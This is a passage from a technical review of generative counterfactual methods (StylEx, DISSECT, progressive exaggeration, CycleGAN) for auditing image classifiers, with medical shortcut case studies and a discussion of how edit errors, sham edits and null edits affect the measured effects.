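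The attributes that matter most on average may not matter most in a particular picture. StylEx can therefore test each attribute separately on that picture and show those with the largest effects. It can also combine attributes, adding the most effective one at each step until the classification changes. In one picture of a leaf, three changes that each had a small effect together changed the classification from "sick" to "healthy".

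Combining edits matters because a classifier may rely on several cues at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* includes a classifier that relies on both hair colour and sex. When only one was edited, the other still supported the original answer, and the decision flipped only about half the time. A failed flip is therefore weak evidence that a cue is irrelevant, and the change in the logit is more informative.

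### Whether people recognise the attributes

In the user study, participants watched four short animations of pictures changing. The two on the left showed the same attribute. One on the right also showed that attribute, and the other showed a different one. Participants had to pick the animation on the right that matched those on the left, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | StyleSpace method of Wu and colleagues | StylEx |
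|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

Other participants described each change in one to four words. For every StylEx attribute except one, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of the attributes from the earlier method.

When van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the matching task with 30 people, 94.0% of the answers were correct for gender and 97.8% for age. The age test used animations from the original paper, so it replicates the human judgements but not the search. For eight out of ten attributes in their naming task, at least 70% of people used the same main word. Only 37% agreed on "bright" for a change the researchers took to be skin colour.

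These results show that an attribute looks much the same from one picture to the next, but not that it affects the classifier's output. The earlier method did as well as StylEx on leaves, even though the attributes it found there had little effect on the output.

### Flipping the classifier's answer

To measure that effect, Lang and colleagues tried to change the classifier's answer for 1,000 pictures by editing up to ten attributes in each. They also ran AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2, which was trained without L_cls and did not take the classifier's output as an input. The table gives the share of pictures whose label flipped.

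| Classifier | StyleSpace method of Wu and colleagues | AttFind with an ordinary StyleGAN2 | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

StylEx does much better than the earlier StyleSpace method, as expected, because the test measures what AttFind selects for. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful because both use AttFind. Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces and a large difference for leaves and wild cats. For retinas, where the classifier detects a swelling called diabetic macular oedema, the method worked only with this training, because the ordinary generator drew only healthy eyes and the search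 had no disease to add or remove.

For cats and dogs, changing ten attributes changed the classifier's answer in only a quarter of the pictures, while changing 40 did so in 94%. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals. A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found that FID rose with the number of attributes changed, meaning the pictures looked less real. After 40 edits, the answer may therefore change partly because the picture looks strange. This replication trained new models on three datasets and supports the original claims, though its pictures had much lower resolution and poorer quality.

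### Whether the generator learns a hidden signal

Including the classifier in training may also produce misleading explanations. L_cls rewards any change that brings the two scores closer, even one that people cannot see. Suppose the generator fails to redraw the swelling in a diseased retina, and the score for disease falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Drawing the swelling would restore the score, but so might adding a faint texture that the classifier is sensitive to. The generator also receives C(x) as an input, which it could use to vary the strength of such a texture. AttFind selects coordinates only by their effect on the score, so it could pick the one that controls the texture.

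It would be even more misleading if one coordinate both changed the shape of a cat's ears and added the texture. People would see the ears change and assume that this caused the change in score.

Other methods have had this problem. The first editor that Shetty and colleagues trained to remove people lowered the classifier's score by adding adversarial noise. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested edits that a diffusion model made under a classifier's guidance. The edits flipped the classifiers' answers, but most of the edited pictures were adversarial examples that did not show the new class. But for a classifier trained to resist attacks, about 70% of the edited pictures passed a separate check of their class. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) notes the same difference between ordinary and robust classifiers, and uses a diffusion model to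 filter out the imperceptible noise.

StylEx is partly protected because the discriminator penalises unrealistic textures and each edit changes only one style value. But a discriminator can miss a faint pattern, and one style value affects a channel across the whole image. The paper's tests rule out only some versions of the problem.

The flip test cannot distinguish a hidden texture from a visible change, since either could flip labels. The 100% result for retinas shows that the generator can control the classifier's output, but not how it does so.

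The user study rules out entirely invisible attributes, at least among the top six for each classifier it covered, but it cannot detect a texture that accompanies a visible change. Similarly, the match with known signs of disease shows that the generator draws medically relevant features and that the edits containing them change the score, but the score could still depend on something else in those edits.

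The face results from the ordinary StyleGAN2 are better evidence. That generator was trained without the classifier, so it could not have developed a hidden signal for it, yet its edits flipped 82.7% of the classifier's answers for gender and 93.0% for age. AttFind could still have selected coordinates with accidental side effects, but the high flip rates do not depend on training the generator with the classifier. The retina results lack this support because the ordinary generator's edits flipped no answers. The evidence against a hidden signal is therefore weakest for retinas, where StylEx improves most on an ordinary GAN.

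A direct check would be to make the same visible change without StylEx. If a StylEx edit that makes a cat's ears droop raises the classifier's logit for "dog" by 1.2, a researcher could retouch the original photograph so that the ears droop and run the classifier on it again. A rise of about 1.1 would suggest that the ears account for the effect, whereas a rise of 0.1 would suggest that something else in the generated picture does.

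Independent replication has not settled the issue either. Van de Geijn and colleagues recovered the same top attributes for perceived age, but they used the original weights. They lacked the time and the original training code to test the effect of training with the classifier. They also trained a small model of their own on handwritten 8s and 9s, but its classifier labeled every image "8", so its output gave the generator no useful information.

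*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a broader version of the objection. It can be hard to tell whether a change made by a generator reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about normal pictures, or an artefact of the search. The paper proposes building the change from causal explanations of the classifier, without a generator, and argues that the most realistic picture is not necessarily the most informative one for an audit. Giving up the generator removes one source of error, but also the main safeguard against changes that people cannot interpret.

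### DISSECT

StylEx trains one generator and then searches thousands of coordinates for useful attributes. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the generator to produce K separate concepts, where the experimenter chooses K. The generator receives a picture x, a concept number k and a target score α, and has to change the picture in the way it has learned for concept k so that the classifier f returns α. Raising α in steps gives a series of pictures in which the concept becomes stronger.

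As in StylEx, the losses reward realism and accurate reconstruction. Another loss requires that changing a picture and then restoring its old score bring back the original. The classifier enters through

−[α log f(x̄) + (1 − α) log(1 − f(x̄))],

where x̄ is the edited picture. For a given α, this is smallest when f(x̄) = α.

These losses would allow all K concepts to be the same, so DISSECT adds a network, the disentangler R, which takes the pictures before and after an edit and predicts which concept changed. Training penalises the generator when R cannot identify the concept. If two concepts both made hair blond, R could not distinguish them better than chance, so the penalty pushes the generator to change the score in a different way for each.

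Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on classifiers with planted cues. In the first test, the classifier accepted a picture of coloured shapes if the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT found both rules, while a modified version of an earlier method found the same one twice. In the second test, smiling faces in the training data always had blond hair or a fringe, and unsmiling faces had neither. One DISSECT concept mainly made the hair blond, and the other added a fringe without changing the hair colour.

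The third dataset contained artificial pictures of skin lesions. A lesion was labelled a melanoma if it had an irregular shape, uneven colours or a large size, but surgical markings also appeared more often beside melanomas. DISSECT found the markings and several of the medical signs. This result is harder to interpret, because a classifier could get every label right without using the markings. Since a program draws these pictures, researchers could add markings to benign lesions and run the classifier again to measure how much it depends on the markings.

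To measure how distinct the concepts were, the team trained a new network to identify which concept had changed between two pictures. The table gives the network's recall, the share of each concept's edits that it identified correctly, for DISSECT and the modified earlier method.

| Pictures | Modified earlier method | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 30.3% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 0.7% | 74.6% |
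| Faces | 15.2% | 96.1% |

A network could also tell concepts apart by faint patterns, so high recall does not mean people would see the difference. The paper includes no human study but suggests one as a useful next step.

The hidden-signal objection applies more strongly to DISSECT than to StylEx, because DISSECT directly rewards the generator for changing the classifier's score, whereas L_cls in StylEx only trains the generator to preserve the score when it reconstructs an image. But DISSECT also had a better test, because the researchers planted the cues and so knew the right answers. The results show that a generator trained with a classifier's signal can reveal real cues, at least when the cues are few and strong.

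Another of the team's tests bears on the objection. They trained a new classifier only on generated pictures and tested it on real ones. If the generated classes differed mainly in a hidden texture, the new classifier would learn that texture and fail on real photographs. For faces, it reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a classifier trained on real pictures. For skin lesions, the figures were 81.0% and 95.4%. The generated faces therefore contain most of the information a classifier needs, but the test covers all the concepts together, so it cannot rule out a hidden signal in any particular one.

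### Finding attributes without the classifier

One way to avoid a hidden signal is to keep the classifier out of the generator's training and use it only to score the edits. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* does this with a pretrained generator, which can be trained on different data from the classifier. The drawback, as with the retinas, is that the generator may not draw what the classifier uses.

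*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which can draw a much wider range of things than StylEx's GAN. For leaves, it found the broader attributes that StylEx had found, such as the colour at the leaf's base, as well as the colour of veins and spots. It also distinguished different beard shapes. A longer list of attributes is useful for choosing what to test, though it may include several names for the same visual change.

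*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) keeps StyleGAN2 but compares two sets of pictures, such as healthy people and patients. It separates the factors common to both sets from those specific to one, and swaps only the specific ones. He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage, because its biases then affect the pictures less. But in an audit, the experimenter wants to find those biases. The classifier can still score the edited pictures, but they would not reveal a shortcut unrelated to the difference between the two groups. Other medical work has used StyleGAN counterfactuals, including *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022), which applies them to chest X-rays.

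Recent methods often get their candidates from sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labels. In *ConceptScope* (2025), a language model names each feature from the images and regions that activate it most. The method aims to find bias in datasets, so it lists what tends to appear with each class. Something can appear with a class without a classifier using it, as the coloured bars showed.

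*SCALE* (2026) uses such features to steer counterfactuals for cancer tissue. Its autoencoder converts the 1,536 numbers that describe each image tile into 12,288 features, most of which are inactive. To represent one concept, the researchers take the tiles that activate it most and average all their feature values. This gives a realistic combination of values, but it also includes anything else those tiles share, so an edit towards the concept may change several things.

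Naming a feature from its strongest examples has a similar weakness. If every example shows a red car, the feature could stand for cars, the colour red or shiny metal. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) addresses this by changing the feature and reconstructing the picture to see what changes. If the car turns blue, the feature represents colour.

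## Auditing medical image classifiers

Besides anatomy, a chest X-ray may show a pacemaker, a tube, a letter marking the patient's left side, or the contrast typical of one hospital's machine. Any of these can be more common among patients with a disease than among healthy people, so a classifier can use them to predict the disease correctly and then fail on images where the two aren't linked. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. An auditor has to find out which features change the classifier's score, and usually needs a clinician to judge whether each one is a sign of disease or a result of how the data was collected.

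### Raising the score in steps

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a GAN to redraw an image so that a classifier gives it a chosen score. The GAN turns one X-ray into a series of images in which the classifier's probability of, say, an enlarged heart rises from near 0 to near 1. The experimenter looks through the series to see what changes.

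The method divides the range of scores into equal bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The classifier f stays fixed while an encoder E, a generator G and a discriminator learn together:

1. The classifier scores the picture x, which gives its original bin c₀.
2. The encoder turns x into a latent vector, and the program picks a target bin c.
3. The generator draws x_c = G(E(x), c).
4. The discriminator judges whether x_c looks real and suits its bin, and the classifier scores it. Training penalises any gap between that score and the target.
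5. The generator draws the original picture twice, once from x and once from x_c.

The last step adds the loss

‖x − G(E(x), c₀)‖₁ + ‖x − G(E(x_c), c₀)‖₁.

The first part requires an accurate reconstruction. The second requires that edits be reversible, so a generator that widens a heart must be able to restore its original width.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who modified this method for their comparison with DISSECT, note that it finds only one way to change the classifier's answer. If a classifier relies on both heart size and image contrast, the series may change both together without showing how much each contributes.

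Singla's team used face images to test whether the method exposes a planted bias. They trained one smile classifier on images in which every smiling person was male, and another on balanced images. When the generator removed a smile, the person's apparent gender changed in 35% of cases for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%.

Online workers mostly missed the change in gender when they looked at series made for the biased classifier. They were asked whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing, and the majority chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the series. The figure is low partly because gender did not change in most of the pictures. But the workers also had an advantage that an auditor lacks, because one of the two answers included the bias.

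### Heart size as a check

The team tested a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,000 patients. A segmentation network outlined the heart in each image. On average, the heart grew as the target score rose, as expected if the classifier responds to heart size.

The generated X-rays were only 128 pixels wide and lost much of the patient's individual anatomy, such as the shape of the collarbones. The team checked whether each generated picture's latent vector was closer to that of its own original than to those of generated versions of other pictures. This was true of 88.0% of faces edited for a smile, but only 27.9% of the X-rays.

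A follow-up paper, *Explaining the black-box smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2022), used larger pictures and a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,000 X-rays. To keep more detail, the researchers averaged the reconstruction error separately within each region, such as the heart and lungs, so that small regions counted as much as large ones. They also penalised the generator when a detector no longer found devices such as pacemakers in the reconstruction. With these changes, pacemakers remained in 52% of edited pictures, up from 40%, and other hardware in 63%, up from 32%. These figures are approximate because the detector was only 80% accurate.

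Preserving devices helps a radiologist recognise the patient, but it could hide a shortcut. If a classifier treated a pacemaker as evidence of heart disease, the most informative edit would remove the pacemaker, which this training discourages. The researchers report that pacemakers had little influence on their classifier. Leaving this loss out would be safer in an audit where devices are the suspected shortcut.

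They compared their method with xGEM, which uses a VAE, and with CycleGAN, which learns to translate between normal and abnormal X-rays without using the classifier. The table gives the share of edits that moved the classifier's score by more than 0.8.

| Method | Enlarged heart | Fluid around the lungs | Fluid in the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive exaggeration | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| xGEM | 91% | 97% | 66% |
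| CycleGAN | 43% | 49% | 57% |

CycleGAN's images had the best FID, a measure of realism, but about half of them did not change the classifier's prediction, so an image of disease can be realistic without containing the features a particular classifier responds to.

To compare the edits with medical knowledge, the team measured the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A value above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. For fluid around the lungs, they checked whether the sharp corner at the bottom of each lung had become blunt. Both measures changed in the expected direction, and the differences were too consistent to be chance.

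Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features, and they describe the average change in each measure as its causal effect on the classifier's task. But their program sets the classifier's score and measures the resulting heart width. To measure the effect of heart size, one would set the width and measure the score, as in the definition of CaCE. The generator learned from X-rays in which large hearts accompany other signs, so it may widen the heart while some other change raises the score. The result is consistent with a classifier that uses heart size, but widening only the heart would be a better test.

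### Radiology residents' ratings

The 2022 study also had 12 radiology residents assess explanations of the classifier's decisions on six X-rays. They saw each decision first without an explanation, then with a heatmap, a CycleGAN video and a progressive exaggeration video, in random order. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the system had made its assessment.

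| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.14 |
| Heatmap | 3.31 |
| CycleGAN | 3.24 |
| Progressive exaggeration | 3.72 |

Only the difference between progressive exaggeration and no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.018). The analysis treated the 72 answers for each kind of explanation as independent, although they came from 12 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. In 57% of responses to the final question, participants chose progressive exaggeration as the most helpful explanation.

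The ratings measure whether residents felt they understood the classifier, not whether their understanding was correct. Even when residents were shown no explanation, 23 responses linked good understanding to the decision being correct, or assumed that the system measured the heart as a radiologist would. A video of a growing heart could reinforce that assumption even if it is false.

The residents also mentioned changes in density, contrast or other features unrelated to heart size, in 17 responses about progressive exaggeration and 17 about CycleGAN. For progressive exaggeration, the researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate these features with the diagnosis, which would be a shortcut. But CycleGAN does not use the classifier, so the changes may reflect differences between the normal and abnormal X-rays, or the way a GAN redraws them.

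In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence that each of 240 predictions was correct, once with heatmaps and once with a counterfactual animation made by an autoencoder. Such ratings are useful because researchers can compare them with the true diagnosis to find out whether an explanation raises confidence only when the classifier is right.

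Clinicians can also judge edits that change one attribute at a time. Atad and colleagues adapted StylEx to chest X-rays and asked radiologists at their university hospital whether the counterfactuals were clinically relevant. Editing attributes separately lets a radiologist accept a change in the heart and reject a change in contrast, which a progressive series may combine.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

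Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals. This happened because researchers had often combined COVID-19 X-rays from one source with negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

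According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team looked for these shortcuts using heatmaps, generated images and manual edits. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science department, lists text markers and patient positioning among the shortcuts.

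The generated images came from a CycleGAN. One generator learns to make a negative X-ray look like a positive one, and a second learns the reverse. Each has a discriminator that compares its output with real X-rays of the target kind. Applying both generators in turn must restore the original image, which discourages unnecessary changes. If positive X-rays often have a certain marker in the corner, the first generator will tend to add it.

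Because the CycleGAN does not use the classifier, its changes show how the two groups of X-rays differ but not which differences the classifier uses. Editing an X-ray by hand can help identify those. For example, if replacing the marker in the corner with one from a negative X-ray barely changes the score, the classifier ignores that difference, at least in this picture.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on data from another hospital do not prove that a classifier relies on signs of disease, because the new data may contain the same shortcuts. An edited image can still reveal that the classifier depends on a shortcut, because the edit breaks the link between the shortcut and the disease.

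Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, and checks whether any can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance. It found that the two groups differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. The method tests only for shortcuts that someone has built a detector for, so a dataset that passes may still contain others.

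### Dermatologists name the changes

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee later worked with dermatologists to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless skin lesions that resemble them (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*). They used a generative model to alter photographs so that a classifier gave a different answer, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms.

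The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. They also responded to possibly undesirable features, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

A counterfactual image found by search can differ from the original in several features at once, so the dermatologists' descriptions are still hypotheses about what changed the score. Colour balance is easy to test separately by adjusting it in the original photograph and running the classifier again. Changing only the pigment pattern is harder and would require a generator or skilled retouching.

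It can also be unclear whether a feature is a shortcut. The texture of the surrounding skin may reflect sun damage, which is relevant to melanoma risk, or it may reflect the camera and lighting. A dermatologist can recognise sun damage, but testing whether the classifier responds to it would require images in which skin texture and image quality vary independently.

### Does debiased training remove the shortcut?

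Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used X-rays with known shortcuts to test both a classifier and an attempt to correct it. In the first dataset, they drew a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of most pictures of patients with pneumonia and of a few pictures of healthy people:

| | With dot | Without dot |
|---|---|---|
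| Pneumonia | 5,413 | 1,526 |
| Healthy | 883 | 7,968 |

A classifier that looked only for the dot would be right about 13,381 of these 15,790 pictures (85%), but wrong about every patient without a dot and every healthy person with one. The second dataset had a more realistic shortcut. Medical devices appeared in 2,600 of 2,860 X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs, but in only 350 of 3,806 X-rays of healthy people.

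Ordinary training minimises the average error over all pictures, so mistakes in small groups have little effect. The researchers compared it with Group-DRO, a method that measures error separately in each of the four groups and prioritises the group with the largest. Under Group-DRO, a classifier cannot do well by relying on the dot, because it would fail completely in two groups.

For each classifier, they trained a CycleGAN to turn sick X-rays into healthy ones and the reverse. Unlike the CycleGAN in the COVID-19 audit, this one also had to change the classifier's answer. To measure whether it changed the shortcut, the team trained a separate network d to detect the dot or the devices and computed

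SCLS = |d(x) − d(x_cf)|,

where x is the original X-ray and x_cf the counterfactual. SCLS stands for Spurious Correlation Latching Score. If d gives a probability of 0.95 for a device in the original and 0.10 in the counterfactual, the score is 0.85. A high value means that the edit added or removed the shortcut.

| Shortcut and training | Change in the classifier's score | SCLS |
|---|---|---|
| Dot, ordinary | 0.91 | 0.80 |
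| Dot, Group-DRO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Devices, ordinary | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Devices, Group-DRO | 0.89 | 0.22 |

All four sets of edits changed the classifier's score by about the same amount, so a flip test would not have revealed the shortcut. For the ordinary classifiers, the counterfactuals mostly removed or added the dot or device. For the Group-DRO classifiers, they changed the areas of the lungs where the disease appears and left the devices in place.

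SCLS describes the edited picture, so it can be affected by the generator's training as well as by the classifier. Most healthy X-rays in these datasets have no dot or device, so the discriminator for healthy pictures pushes the generator to remove one even if the classifier doesn't use it. This may explain why SCLS did not fall to zero. It is unlikely to explain the large difference between the two kinds of training, because the datasets were the same. The Group-DRO classifiers also did better on real X-rays from the two small groups, which is independent evidence that they relied less on the shortcut.

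The method works best for a shortcut that someone already knows about. Both d and Group-DRO need labels for which pictures contain it. For the black dot, an even simpler test is to compare the classifier's scores on the same picture with and without the dot. The counterfactuals are more useful when nobody knows the shortcut, because a person may notice that the largest changes are around a pacemaker instead of in the lungs.

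### Counterfactuals made from the data alone

The classifier-free method of He and Gori swaps what is specific to one of two sets of pictures. For brain scans with and without tumours, it works like this:

1. An encoder turns each picture into a StyleGAN2 latent vector w.
2. A separating network splits w into a common part c and a salient part s, which should add up to w.
3. A discriminator tries to tell from c alone which set the picture came from, and a further network tries to predict s from c. The separating network learns to make both fail.
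4. To add a tumour to healthy scan x, the generator combines its common part with the salient part from a patient's scan y, and draws G(c_x + s_y).

A final stage restores fine detail by editing the activations of a middle layer, as StyleFeatureEditor does.

The separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier could identify the set with 95% accuracy from the salient part and 58% from the common part; 50% would mean that the common part held no information about the tumour. The method can also give both sets a salient part, which matters when each set has its own disease. On retinal scans of diabetic macular oedema and drusen (deposits beneath the retina), using a salient part for both sets raised the share of swapped pictures that a classifier assigned to the intended disease from 69% to 86%.

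For brain scans, He and Gori compared their edits with those of several methods based on diffusion models. Their edits changed a classifier's answer in 95.3% of cases when adding a tumour and 91.4% when removing one. The classifier-guided method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reached 97.7% and 89.5%. It also changed the pixels much less, by an average of 0.003 against 0.021 when adding tumours. However, He and Gori's images had a better FID and took 0.25 seconds each instead of 21.

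Edited scans can show how a disease typically changes an organ. Comparing a patient's scan with a version edited to look healthy can also indicate where the abnormality is. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) similarly measures the difference between an image and its counterfactual, and tests the method on tuberculosis and brain tumours.

But the method learns whatever distinguishes two sets of pictures, which may include more than the disease. Suppose one hospital supplied all the healthy scans and another all the scans with tumours, and each hospital put its own mark in the corner of its scans. The mark would help to distinguish the sets, as the tumour would, so the salient part could contain both. Leaving out the classifier removes its bias but not the bias in the data. He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data do not determine a unique separation and the method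 cannot discover causes.

The pictures alone also cannot show how a particular model works. If one classifier trained on those scans relied only on the tumour and another only on the mark, the method would produce the same counterfactuals for both, and swapping the tumour and mark together would change both classifiers' outputs. To tell the classifiers apart, an auditor would have to change only the tumour in one version and only the mark in another, then run both classifiers on each.

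## How an edit can mislead the test

If a classifier's score falls after an edit, the fall may not accurately measure the effect of the concept that the experimenter meant to change. The edit may have left part of that concept in the picture, changed other concepts too, or added artefacts such as smudges, seams or faint textures. These errors can add up or cancel out, so a plausible result does not show that the edit was good.

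### Adding up the errors

As an approximation,

measured change = (share of the concept changed × effect of changing all of it) + leakage + artefacts.

Leakage and artefacts here mean their effects on the classifier's score, so an unintended change that the classifier ignores counts as zero.

Suppose that removing every tree from a set of park photographs would lower the average score for "park" by 0.10. The editor removes only half of the trees. It also darkens the sky, which lowers the score by 0.04, and leaves smudges where the trees stood, which lower it by another 0.03. The measured change is

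0.5 × (−0.10) − 0.04 − 0.03 = −0.12.

An auditor who took this as the effect of the trees would be nearly right, but only by luck, because less than half of the change comes from the trees. If the editor had brightened the sky and raised the score by 0.04, the same test would have given −0.04.

The formula is linear, so it is accurate only if removing half of the trees has half the effect and the contributions add. Either condition may fail. A classifier that responds to the presence of any tree would keep the same score until the last tree was removed. If the score is close to 0, darkening the sky might lower it by 0.04 while the trees are there but by almost nothing once they are gone.

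Averaging over pictures can also mislead. Suppose half of the pictures have small trees, with an effect of −0.02, and the editor removes all of them. The other half have large trees, with an effect of −0.18, and the editor removes none. The average share removed is 0.5 and the average effect is −0.10, so the formula predicts a contribution of −0.05 from the trees. The test would measure −0.01, because the editor removes only the small trees. An auditor should measure the share separately for each picture and check whether the edits that fail are the ones that matter most.

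### What each control recovers

To measure the share of trees an edit removed, the auditor can run a segmentation network on the pictures before and after the edit, or ask people to mark the trees that remain. To detect leakage, the auditor needs to check other concepts in the same way, using people or models that had no part in making the edit. To control for artefacts, the auditor needs a sham edit, which disturbs the picture as much as the real edit but leaves the concept in place. An unedited reconstruction is a weaker control because it includes the errors from redrawing a picture but not those from changing it.

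In the example, the segmenter still detects half of the trees, and the sham edit lowers the score by 0.03. The check on other concepts shows a darker sky, but not how much the sky affected the score. To measure that, the auditor has to darken the sky by the same amount in a picture that still has its trees. Doing so lowers the score by 0.04.

| Controls used | Calculation | Estimated effect of the trees |
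|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Share | −0.12 / 0.5 | −0.24 |
| Sham edit | −0.12 + 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Share and sham edit | (−0.12 + 0.03) / 0.5 | −0.18 |
| Share, sham edit and darker sky | (−0.12 + 0.03 + 0.04) / 0.5 | −0.10 |

Adding a control can make the estimate less accurate. Dividing by the share also doubles any remaining errors, so an auditor who corrects for the share and the artefacts but overlooks the sky gets a less accurate estimate than one who corrects nothing. Publishing the separate measurements is therefore better than publishing a single corrected figure.

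The last row is exact only because the invented classifier obeys the formula. With a real classifier, the auditor would not know whether the second half of the trees matters as much as the first. Removing a quarter, a half and three quarters of them would show whether the score falls in proportion, but the auditor would still have to guess the effect of removing them all unless some pictures lost every tree. The auditor would also miss any leakage that nobody checked for. If a bench disappeared along with the trees and the segmenter had no label for benches, the estimate would still include the bench's effect.

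### Null edits and sham edits

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes formal versions of some of these checks:

- Composition measures how far a picture drifts under a null edit, which sets a concept to the value it already has. The experimenter can repeat the null edit several times to make small errors visible.
- Reversibility measures how closely the picture returns to the original after an edit and its opposite.
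- Effectiveness measures whether a separate predictor for each attribute finds the intended value in the edited picture.

Effectiveness corresponds to the share changed for the edited concept, and it can reveal leakage into concepts that should have stayed the same. Its weakness is that it relies on predictors, which in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) are trained on the observed data and can learn the correlations in it. For example, a tree predictor that relied partly on lawns could detect trees in a park after an edit had removed them all.

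High scores on composition and reversibility do not prove that an editor works. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a model that always returns the original picture gets a perfect score on both. In an audit, such an editor would make every concept look irrelevant to every classifier.

A null edit is also a poor substitute for a sham edit. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes an editor that passes the null test by construction. At each step, it moves the picture's latent representation by the difference between its predictions for the target and original attributes. If the attributes are the same, the difference is zero and the representation doesn't move. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether the editor leaves smudges when the attributes differ.

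*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control closer to a sham edit. It studies whether vision-language models mention the objects that affect their answers, and measures each object's importance by removing it with an image editor. For the control, the same editor is told to preserve the picture. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than the control did, so errors from redrawing the picture cannot explain the whole effect. But in the control the editor does not have to invent the background behind an object, so the control probably disturbs the picture less than removing an object does.

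The same study also separates the removed objects into those relevant to the question and those that should be irrelevant to it. Removing an irrelevant object also leaves a filled hole, so it is a better sham edit in that respect. It works as a sham only if the model ignores the object, and auditors are often looking for cases where the model doesn't.

Switching off random units in a GAN can serve as a sham edit, but it may change the picture more or less than switching off the chosen units. An auditor could adjust the number of random units until both edits have the same average LPIPS distance from the original. Even then, the two edits may damage different parts of the picture. If the sham smudges the lawn and the classifier relies on lawns, subtracting the sham's effect from the real edit's effect would overcorrect.

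### Filtering out bad edits

It is sometimes easier to discard faulty edits than to correct for their effects. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses recent editors, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and notes that they can introduce unintended changes. It outlines the object that the edit should affect, then requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. An edit that did nothing would fail the first requirement, and one that darkened the sky outside the outline would fail the second. An edit that changed the object in the wrong way, such as by turning a tree into a lamp post, would still pass both.

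The study of vision-language models rejects a pair of pictures if more than 20% of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the intended object. Only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other passed all the filters. Three people then judged 60 pairs, and in 93.3% of their judgments the editor had removed the right object. This suggests that the edits in the remaining pairs are mostly reliable, but, like other filtered sets of inpainted pictures, these pairs mainly cover objects that are easy to remove.

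The wording is another source of leakage in editors that follow written instructions. In an example from *Causal-Adapter* (2025), an edit with the word "old" gave a man glasses under one description of the original picture but not under another. An audit of age bias based on one wording could therefore measure the effect of glasses. Using several wordings and reporting how much the results vary would expose the problem, unless every wording had the same side effect.

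### Null results and what a generator cannot draw

If the score does not change, the classifier may ignore trees, or the editor may not have removed any. Two effects of the edit may also have cancelled out, for example if removing half of the trees lowered the score by 0.05 and an unintended brightening of the sky raised it by 0.05.

A weak edit also needs many more pictures. Suppose the change in score varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average over n pictures has a standard error of 0.1/√n. If removing every tree changes the score by −0.10 on average, four pictures are enough to make the effect twice the standard error. If the editor removes only a tenth of the trees and the average change is −0.01, reaching the same ratio takes 400 pictures.

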